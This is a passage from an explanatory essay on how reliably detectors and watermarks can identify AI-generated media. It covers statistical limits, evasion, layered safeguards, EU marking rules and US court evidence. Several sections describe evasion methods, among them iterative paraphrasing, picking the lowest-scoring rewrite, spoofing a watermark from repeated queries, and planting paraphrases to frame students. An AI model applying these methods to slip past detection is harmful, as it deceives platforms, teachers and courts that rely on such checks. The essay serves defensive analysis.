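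Two coins can illustrate the margin. The authentic source's coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the evader's lands heads 50% of the time. In 100 tosses, the evader has to turn about 20 tails into heads to match the authentic coin, so the margin is 0.2 changes per toss. If random noise instead flips each toss with a probability of 0.2, it turns about ten heads into tails and ten tails into heads. That leaves about 50 heads, so the analyst can still tell the coins apart. The noise changes about as many tosses as the evader would, but the evader chooses which ones. A detector can therefore be robust to a given amount of random damage without being secure against the same amount of deliberate change.

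The margin stays the same if the players must learn about X from a shared training sequence, though this version generally favours the evader. *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (2017) extends the game to an evader who tampers with the analyst's training data. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) allows a separate amount of distortion for each source, which can represent reversal as well as laundering.

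Nobody can calculate this margin for real photographs, because neighbouring pixels depend on each other and an analyst can use patterns that the game leaves out. The first attack on JPEG forensics repaired the frequencies of the coefficients, but Valenzise and colleagues still detected it from the noise it added. The budget is also hard to set, because the evader's limit is whether people notice the change.

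### The total variation bound

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit that applies to every detector. Let M be the distribution of machine text and H the distribution of human text. The total variation distance between them is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of texts A:

TV = max |M(A) − H(A)|.

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. A detector at a given threshold flags some set of texts, so its TPR can exceed its FPR by at most TV. At a false-positive rate of u, the TPR is therefore at most u + TV, and never more than 1. The area under this limit is

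AUC ≤ (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| Total variation distance | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

At a distance of 0.5, a detector could have a fairly high AUC but would miss about half of machine text at a 1% false-positive rate.

The bound is a theorem, but the argument that detection will keep getting harder also depends on better language models bringing the distance closer to zero. Sadasivan and colleagues found smaller estimated distances for larger models, both on artificial text with a known distribution and in comparisons of GPT-2's output with web text. But GPT-2 is a base model, and instruction tuning seems to give today's assistants a more recognisable style, so a more capable assistant need not write more like a typical person. Watermarking also increases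 the distance by design, at least until someone rewrites the text.

### Many samples from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that an analyst often has more than one sample. A suspicious social media account may have hundreds of posts. For n independent posts, the distance between a machine's collection and a human's is

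TVₙ = 1 − exp(−nI + o(n)),

where I is a positive constant unless the two distributions are identical, and o(n) is a term that becomes negligible compared with n. The distance therefore approaches 1 exponentially as posts accumulate. In Chakraborty and colleagues' formula, the number of posts an analyst needs grows as 1/TV², so halving the distance for a single post quadruples the number.

Suppose machine and human posts differ only in one feature, which appears in 55% of machine posts and 45% of human posts, a distance of 0.1. Among 400 posts, a machine account would have about 220 with the feature and a human account about 180, each with a standard deviation of about 10. Flagging every account with at least 204 such posts would catch about 95% of machine accounts and wrongly flag about 1% of human accounts. With a single post, no detector could catch more than 11% of machine posts at that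 false-positive rate.

In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two independent passages instead of one. Paraphrasing lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, but that detector still improved as the texts got longer. The generators in these experiments all date from 2023 or earlier.

The reply doesn't help a teacher with one essay or an insurer with one photograph. An analyst needs more posts if the posts depend on each other, as Chakraborty and colleagues show, or if the account's owner writes some of them. If a machine writes only half the posts in the example, the expected count falls from 220 to 200, and the analyst needs about 1,600 posts for the same accuracy.

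A more serious problem is that one person's posts are not a random sample of human writing. Someone whose style includes the feature in 55% of posts will look exactly like a machine, and more posts will only make the analyst more confident in the wrong verdict.

### Processing everything or only the fakes

A result called the data-processing inequality explains why platforms make detection harder. Let P and Q be the distributions of fake and authentic files, and let T be any processing that treats both in the same way. Then

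TV(T(P), T(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q).

An analyst with the unprocessed files could apply T to them and then run any test that works on processed files, so shared processing can't add evidence.

The inequality does not apply if an evader processes only the fakes. In an invented example, a filter erases the generator's trace from half of the files that have it, but also softens every file it processes.

| What goes through the filter | Fakes with the trace | Photographs with the trace | Soft fakes | Soft photographs |
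|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Everything | 40% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the fakes | 40% | 10% | 100% | 5% |

Filtering everything narrows the gap in the trace from 70 percentage points to 35 and makes softness useless as evidence. Filtering only the fakes narrows the gap in the trace to 30 points but opens a 95-point gap in softness, so the fakes become easier to catch if the analyst looks for softness.

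Böhme and Kirchner's definition of a reliable attack covers every difference between laundered and authentic images. For example, someone who adds another camera's noise pattern to a photograph may leave a distorted remnant of the true camera's pattern, and a careful analyst could find both.

A detector might not use softness even where it would be useful evidence. Succinct Labs edited only AI images, yet most of the detectors in its test rated the edited versions as more authentic.

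Unequal processing can also mislead developers. *Beyond Semantic Features* (2025) points out that in training collections, generated pictures are often PNG files and authentic ones JPEGs. A detector may then learn to recognise JPEG compression instead of the generator. Such a detector will do well on a test with the same imbalance, but badly once both kinds of picture have been processed by the same platform.

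Authentic pictures that have lost quality can also cause false alarms. In 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested detection tools on 15 authentic images. Hive and Sightengine classified all 15 as authentic, but other tools flagged some as AI-generated. The chief executive of ZeroGPT, a detection company, attributed such errors to processing like resizing and compression.

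A real detector can still improve after shared processing, because the inequality limits only the best possible detector. For instance, speech enhancement helped some detectors with noisy recordings by making existing evidence easier to use.

### Who moves last

In Barni and Tondi's basic game, the order of moves hardly matters because the analyst has one best rule whatever the evader does. In practice, nobody knows the distribution of all authentic photographs, so analysts have no such rule, and whoever moves last can exploit the other side's choices. Between 2010 and 2013, the advantage shifted several times in this way between analysts detecting JPEG traces and evaders hiding them.

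Whether the detector or the evader acts last depends on when somebody needs the verdict. A platform that checks uploads has to choose its detector before the evader chooses a file. An investigator who examines the same file years later can use a newer detector, and the evader can no longer change the investigator's copy. With watermarks, a delay helps the evader instead, because the operator fixes the mark when the generator makes the picture, and anyone who later discovers how to remove it can apply the method to every older picture.

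Evaders can also adapt quickly. The language model in Li and colleagues' experiment needed at most three attempts to write each working program. A detector's developer has to collect new examples, retrain the model and check for false alarms, while new generators continue to appear. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (2026) reports that freely available detectors recognised images from recent commercial generators only 18–30% of the time on average, and that the detectors' training data mattered more than their design.

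Popular evasion methods may lose their advantage because detector developers can study them and train on the results. In Li and colleagues' tests, none of the most successful combinations included tools based on code repositories. The researchers suggest that developers may already have accounted for these techniques.

### What the detector's answers are worth

Suppose an evader makes ten versions of a fake, two of which would get past the detector. If the evader can't see the detector's results, they have to pick a version at random and succeed 20% of the time. If they can see whether each version passes, they can choose one that does and always succeed.

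Sadasivan and colleagues measured this advantage for text. At a 1% false-positive rate, paraphrasing lowered an OpenAI classifier's detection rate from 100% to about 92%. When the evader made ten paraphrases of each text and used the lowest-scoring one, the rate fell to 80%. Paraphrasing was more effective against a green-list watermark, where five successive rewrites reduced detection from over 99% to below 20%, and choosing the lowest-scoring version reduced it to 4%. Human raters judged that about 70% of the rewrites from one paraphraser preserved the content well.

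Seeing the target detector's answers matters less if the evader can practise on similar detectors. In Mavali and colleagues' tests, the best attack computed on other detectors reduced the target's performance far more than querying the target did.

Access to a generator can also be enough to imitate its watermark. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked language model a million times to estimate which words it favoured after each of 181 common words. They then built a tool that helped people write with those words. The watermark detector's AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.013, so it almost always rated the human writing as more likely to be watermarked than the model's.

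### Whether detection must lose

Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, argue that generators have a permanent advantage because they can keep improving until no difference remains. They prove that if generated and authentic images have the same distribution, and a share π of all images is generated, no detector can be more accurate than

max(π, 1 − π).

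If 10 in 1,000 images are generated, calling every image authentic gives an accuracy of 99%, and no detector can beat that.

The proof doesn't show that generators will ever reach this point, and in Aczel and colleagues' own experiments, generated images often still contained enough evidence to be detected. They trained generators on 19 collections of images, all at 32 by 32 pixels, and tested six detectors. Detection was hardest for very simple images, which the generators copied almost perfectly. Small detectors also did poorly on very varied images, but larger ones did much better, and a fine-tuned network was nearly perfect on most collections. When the researchers generated medical scans at 128 by 128 pixels, all the detectors were very accurate. The extra pixels provided more evidence, just as extra posts help an analyst identify a machine account. However, these conditions favoured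 detection, because each detector had been trained on images from the generator it was tested against, and nobody had processed the test images to evade detection.

Several detectors also still worked after processing. Jiang and colleagues' video detector lost little accuracy after one strong re-encoding, although nobody had chosen the compression to defeat it. The SERUM watermark usually survived deliberate removal attempts, probably because its pattern influences the whole composition. Google's and OpenAI's filters gave mostly the same verdicts on pornography after each fixed edit, because those edits didn't remove the content that the filters detect.

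These results show that detection does not inevitably fail. The evidence that it fails is much stronger when a detector relies on a trace the evader doesn't need to keep, judges one file at a time and answers repeated queries. Under those conditions, Li and colleagues were able to get a version of more than 80% of the images each detector had initially caught past that detector.

Evidence based on meaning is harder to remove, but repeated paraphrasing can still weaken it. A company can store everything its language model writes and search this database for passages that resemble a suspect text. In Sadasivan and colleagues' tests, such a system recognised almost all machine text after one paraphrase, but less than about 60% after five. It was also easy to turn against honest writers. A malicious teacher could ask the model to paraphrase a student's essay, which would put the paraphrase in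 the database. The system would then match the student's original to the paraphrase and report the essay as AI-generated, as happened every time in the tests.

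## Using detectors as a safety layer

A detector that some people can evade may still be worth running as one of several safeguards against harmful material. Its value depends largely on how common that material is and on whether the other safeguards fail on the same files as the detector.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a platform receives a million uploads, 1% of them AI-generated, and sets its detector to a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector then wrongly flags 9,900 of the 990,000 authentic uploads, however many fakes it catches. The table compares a detector that catches 98% of fakes, close to the best results on unprocessed material, with one that catches 14%, as WaveRep did on reposted videos.

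| | Detector that catches 98% | Detector that catches 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught, of 10,000 | 9,800 | 1,400 |
| Authentic items wrongly flagged | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 12% |
| Share of fakes among unflagged items | 0.02% | 0.87% |

Half of the better detector's flags are false, as are seven in eight of the weaker detector's. A clean result from the weaker detector lowers the chance that an upload is AI-generated only slightly, from 1% to 0.87%.

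Whether to act on a flag depends on the cost of mistakes. Let B be the benefit of acting on a fake, C the harm of acting on an authentic item, and π the share of uploads that are fake. Acting on every flag does more good than harm if

TPR · π · B > FPR · (1 − π) · C.

For the better detector, this becomes 9,800B > 9,900C, so the benefit must be slightly larger than the harm. For the weaker one, the benefit must be about seven times the harm.

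Removal will rarely meet that second condition, because deleting an authentic video of a war crime can do as much harm as leaving a fake online. A wrong label does less damage than a wrong removal, but it can still discredit a real event. If seven in eight labels are wrong, people will probably learn to ignore them.

A detector's errors do the least harm when people review its flags, as long as the reviewers correct those errors. At two minutes per item, reviewers would need about 660 hours to check the better detector's flags and would find 15 fakes an hour. Checking the weaker detector's flags would take about 380 hours, and reviewers would find fewer than four fakes an hour.

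A larger share of a detector's flags are correct when fakes are more common. If 10% of uploads were AI-generated, 92% of the better detector's flags would be correct, compared with 61% of the weaker one's. An insurer that checks only suspicious claims can therefore rely more on a detector's flags than a platform that checks every upload.

### Human reviewers

The estimate of 15 fakes an hour assumes that reviewers recognise a fake when they see one, but data from the research organisation Epoch AI suggest that they often won't. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults identified about 71% of images from early versions of the generator Midjourney, but only 54% of images from models released since 2025.

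*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) also found 54% accuracy, with 165 people and 120 deliberately difficult pictures. Participants improved little over repeated attempts. They spent only about seven seconds on each picture, so professional reviewers might do better. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues) found 62% accuracy in a much larger online quiz, with about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 people.

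Suppose reviewers correctly judge 54% of the items the better detector flags, whether authentic or fake. They would confirm the flags on 5,292 of the 9,800 fakes and 4,554 of the 9,900 authentic items. The share of correct flags would rise only from 50% to 54%, and the reviewers would release 4,508 fakes that the detector had caught.

Natural talent doesn't solve this problem. TechSpot describes a test of 125 people at two Australian universities, including 36 "super recognizers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. They were only slightly better than the others at spotting AI-generated faces and were just as overconfident. Training is more promising. *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that teaching people which visual cues to look for nearly doubled their accuracy, but facial cues don't help with a picture of a flooded street or a dented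 car.

Reviewers can contribute more by checking evidence outside the picture, which blur and recompression don't change. They can search for earlier copies, check the account's history, compare other witnesses' photographs or ask the uploader for the original file.

### Filters that fail together

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of fakes. If their failures are independent, only 10% of 10%, or 1%, gets past both. If the same processing defeats both filters, up to 10% gets through. In general,

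P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂)),

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With miss rates of 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. A correlation of 0.5 lets 5.5% through, so the second filter provides only half the improvement that independent failures would give.

False alarms combine too. The next table uses the same million uploads and assumes that each filter wrongly flags 1% of authentic items.

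| When the system flags an item | How the filters' errors are related | Fakes caught, of 10,000 | Authentic items flagged, of 990,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter flags it (no second filter) | | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Either filter flags it | Independent | 9,900 | 19,701 |
| Both filters flag it | Independent | 8,100 | 99 |
| Either or both flag it | Identical | 9,000 | 9,900 |

If two filters make independent errors, an operator could send an item to review when either flags it and remove it only when both do. The second filter adds nothing under either rule if it makes the same errors as the first.

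Two classifiers that rely on fine pixel traces are likely to fail together, because recompression weakens all such traces. When Succinct Labs combined the scores of seven commercial detectors, the combinations also lost accuracy after editing.

A classifier and a watermark reader are a better pair, because regeneration erases many watermarks but can also add a trace of the decoder, which some classifiers are designed to detect. An evader might still get past both by blurring the regenerated picture, or by choosing a generator that adds no watermark and whose images the classifier recognises poorly. The average miss rates would then be a poor guide, because the evader has picked a case in which both filters are weak.

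Watermarks and signed records of origin complement each other when files are handled in ordinary ways. For example, a screenshot loses the record but may keep the watermark. A deliberate attack can defeat both, because regenerating the content produces a new file without the record and often without the watermark.

Human and automated reviewers can also share blind spots, as Gemini and the human reviewers did in Liang and colleagues' test.

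Hale (2026), in *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable*, reports research suggesting that watermarking can change how a language model behaves and make it less secure. A company that tested its model's safeguards before adding a watermark would therefore have to test them again.

### Whether partial detection is worth having

Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, defended imperfect watermarks after Reuters found that Meta's tool missed many cropped images. She told Vyas and Davis that catching only 90% of cases would be "still a great leap from 0". Hany Farid, a forensics researcher at the same university, takes a similar view of combining watermarks, signed records and fingerprints. He expects states and other skilled attackers to get around such a system, but thinks industry-wide adoption would still stop a good deal of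 misleading content, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*.

Barrington's 90% is an illustration, but it could be realistic if most people who post fakes don't process them. Suppose a detector catches 98% of unprocessed fakes and 14% of processed ones. If q is the share that somebody has processed, it catches

(1 − q) · 98% + q · 14%

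of all fakes. That is 90% if a tenth of fakes are processed and 56% if half are. The watermarks that fact-checkers found in the fake pictures of Mitch McConnell and the British home secretary show that even widely shared fakes can keep their marks. But q also includes fakes that platforms have recompressed, so it may be large even if few people try to evade detection.

The share of fakes a detector catches can also overstate its benefit. If the 10% of fakes that were post-processed caused 60% of the harm, a detector that caught 90% of all fakes but missed most of the processed ones could catch those responsible for only 48% of the harm.

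Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, argues that these tools may leave people worse off by giving them false confidence in content marked as genuine. A simple model shows when this could happen. Suppose people believe a share b of fakes when there is no detector. With a detector, they believe none of the flagged fakes but a larger share b′ of the unflagged ones. The detector reduces the number of fakes they believe only if

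b′/b < 1/(1 − TPR).

If a detector flags 90% of fakes, it does more harm than good only if people become more than ten times as likely to believe the fakes it misses. If it flags 14%, an increase of about 16% in that likelihood is enough. Barrington could therefore be right about detectors that work well, and Ziv about those that work badly. Experiments on detectors seldom measure what viewers believe afterwards, so it is hard to say how much trust in unflagged fakes rises.

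The best evidence for Ziv's concern comes from Mavali and colleagues, whose strongest attack made detectors fail almost completely without access to their inner workings. The researchers concluded that preventing misuse will also require other approaches.

People trust a better detector more, so each fake it misses can do more damage, according to The Decoder's account of Microsoft's report on authentication. In the model above, total damage still falls unless trust rises faster than misses decline, but a single convincing fake on the eve of an election could matter more than the total.

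An operator can limit false confidence through wording. "No watermark found" is accurate, whereas "authentic" is a conclusion that a missing watermark can't support.

### Proving what is authentic

Succinct Labs and others would rather focus on proving which files are authentic. This makes evasion harder, because a fake needs a forged signature to pass as authentic, and removing its record of origin only leaves it unsigned.

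An unsigned picture should look more suspicious when more authentic pictures are signed. The table again uses a million uploads, 10,000 of them fake, and assumes that no fake has a valid record.

| Share of authentic uploads with a valid record | Authentic uploads without one | Share of fakes among unsigned uploads |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 990,000 | 1% |
| 50% | 495,000 | 2% |
| 90% | 99,000 | 9% |
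| 99% | 9,900 | 50% |

At 99% coverage, a missing record would be about as informative as a flag from the better detector, but at 50% it would mean very little. According to The Decoder, the Google Pixel 10, the Nikon Z6 III and the Canon EOS R1 can sign their pictures, but basic compact cameras typically lack the secure chips needed to do so, and many platforms strip the records. Coverage on an open platform is therefore likely to stay low for some time.

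Signing is more practical where the recipient can insist on it. A newspaper can require its photographers to use signing cameras, and an insurer can ask customers to take pictures in its own app. Even then, a camera could sign a photograph of a screen displaying an AI image. The signature would be valid even though the scene was fake, so signed records can also create false confidence.

### What an operator should establish first

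Before relying on a detector, an operator should have people try to defeat it, with as many attempts as a real evader would get. Measuring only how often a single attempt succeeds would make the detector look far more secure than it is.

The operator also needs the false-positive rate at the threshold in use, measured on authentic files that have been through the same platforms and phones as real uploads. This takes a large sample, because a detector that flags none of n authentic files could still have a false-positive rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Hive and Sightengine flagged none of the 15 authentic images in NewsGuard's test, which is compatible with a rate of up to 18%. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 authentic files with none flagged.

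Limits on public queries slow trial and error, but an evader who practises on other detectors may need only one query to the target, as Mavali and colleagues point out. An operator should therefore test the detector against this attack, even if the public can submit only a few files a day.

Test results also go out of date as generators, codecs and phones change. People were less accurate at spotting images from recent Midjourney models than from early ones, and a detector trained on older images could decline too. Retesting after each major release would reveal a decline before the operator had acted on many incorrect flags.

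The action taken should depend on how confident the detection is. A weak flag can justify moving a file up the review queue or asking for the original. Removing a file or accusing someone requires much stronger evidence, ideally from two methods that fail for different reasons, and the person affected should be able to appeal.

Even a correct flag may not be enough to judge a person's contribution. *Watermarks are not the solution* (Earp et al., 2026) argues that AI-influenced wording may be only weakly related to how much intellectual work a person did. A university that found a genuine watermark in an essay would still have to ask how the student had used the AI.

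### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

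The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July. According to the Commission, companies that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate.

The code requires most images, audio and video to carry at least a signed metadata record and an invisible watermark, because no single technique meets all the legal requirements. Plain text needs only a watermark, and very short text is exempt. Classifiers that look for unintended traces are optional because the code describes them as not mature enough to meet the Act's standards. That judgement fits the evidence from processed images, video and speech.

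The code covers several of the conditions for relying on a detector, but leaves a good deal to the companies.

| Condition | What signatories must do | What the code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests against evaders | Test against removal, regeneration, copying and modification of marks | Companies choose the attacks, and outside testers are optional |
| Error rates | Measure them on their own output and other content, and after processing | There is no maximum error rate and no fixed false-positive rate for comparisons |
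| Query limits | Nothing binding, though the code encourages limits | Companies must reconcile limits with free access |
| Retesting | Test before release and regularly afterwards | There is no set interval |
| Fitting action | Present results clearly and, where feasible, name the technique behind them | Platforms, schools and employers decide what to do with a result |

The lack of a fixed false-positive rate is a serious gap. One company could report 95% detection at a 5% false-positive rate and another 85% at 0.1%, and a reader who saw only the detection rates would prefer the first. If 1% of a million uploads were fake, the first company's detector would wrongly flag 49,500 genuine uploads and the second's would flag 990. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that there are no common benchmarks yet, so companies will initially rely on their own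 tests.

Under the code, a company's layered marks are judged together instead of one at a time. This more careful approach can show whether regeneration removes both marks, but only if the company applies the same attack to both and counts the files that lose both.

Access is harder to get right. Under the code, if the public can see a system's output, they must also be able to use its detector, generally for free. Regulators, journalists, researchers and several other groups get unlimited free checks. Evaders can use the public version too, so query limits and resistance to repeated attempts matter more than they would for a private tool. The exception is text watermarks, whose detectors companies may restrict to verified experts until the technology becomes more reliable.

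The rules also restrict AI companies more than evaders. Signatories must prohibit people from deliberately removing the metadata marks, but a notice in the documentation is enough for free and open-source systems. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, objects that the burden will fall most heavily on people who use AI properly. The objection is strongest for text, because a paraphrase can remove the mark and an honest writer has little reason to remove it. It is weaker for pictures, because a watermark can help fact-checkers trace a fake if its maker didn't remove the mark.

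Article 50 also requires anyone who makes deepfakes with AI systems to disclose them, with exceptions. According to Garina's account of the draft guidelines, these duties generally don't apply to platforms that only host other people's content. The Act's marking rules therefore don't determine whether a platform should label, remove or ignore a file that a detector has flagged.

### Detector results in US courts

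US federal courts have no special rule for AI detector results. Expert testimony about them must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. According to Law360, a proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standard when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert. It would probably cover a lawyer who submits a detector's result on a disputed video without expert testimony.

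The proposal has stalled. After two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended no action for now and announced further study of the rule and deepfakes. According to LexVisio (2026), the American Bar Association had called the rule redundant because existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. The committee scheduled a small conference with technical experts and practitioners for 15 October 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

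The committee had earlier decided that existing rules were sufficient for deepfakes but kept a draft rule in reserve. Judges therefore have to assess detector evidence case by case, and error rates at a known threshold would help them.

Suppose the other evidence makes a recording equally likely to be fake or authentic. A flag from a detector with a TPR of 14% and an FPR of 1% raises the chance that it is fake to 93%. Without a flag, the chance falls only to 46%. A lawyer could truthfully tell a jury that the detector found nothing suspicious in the recording, although this is almost no evidence that it is authentic.

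The 93% also depends on the false-positive rate for recordings of that kind. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of genuine phone calls that have been through the same codec, a flag raises the chance only to 58%. The EU code would give the parties a signed copy of a detector's result, with a timestamp and a hash of the file. This would help establish which file somebody checked and when, but the court would still need the error rates.
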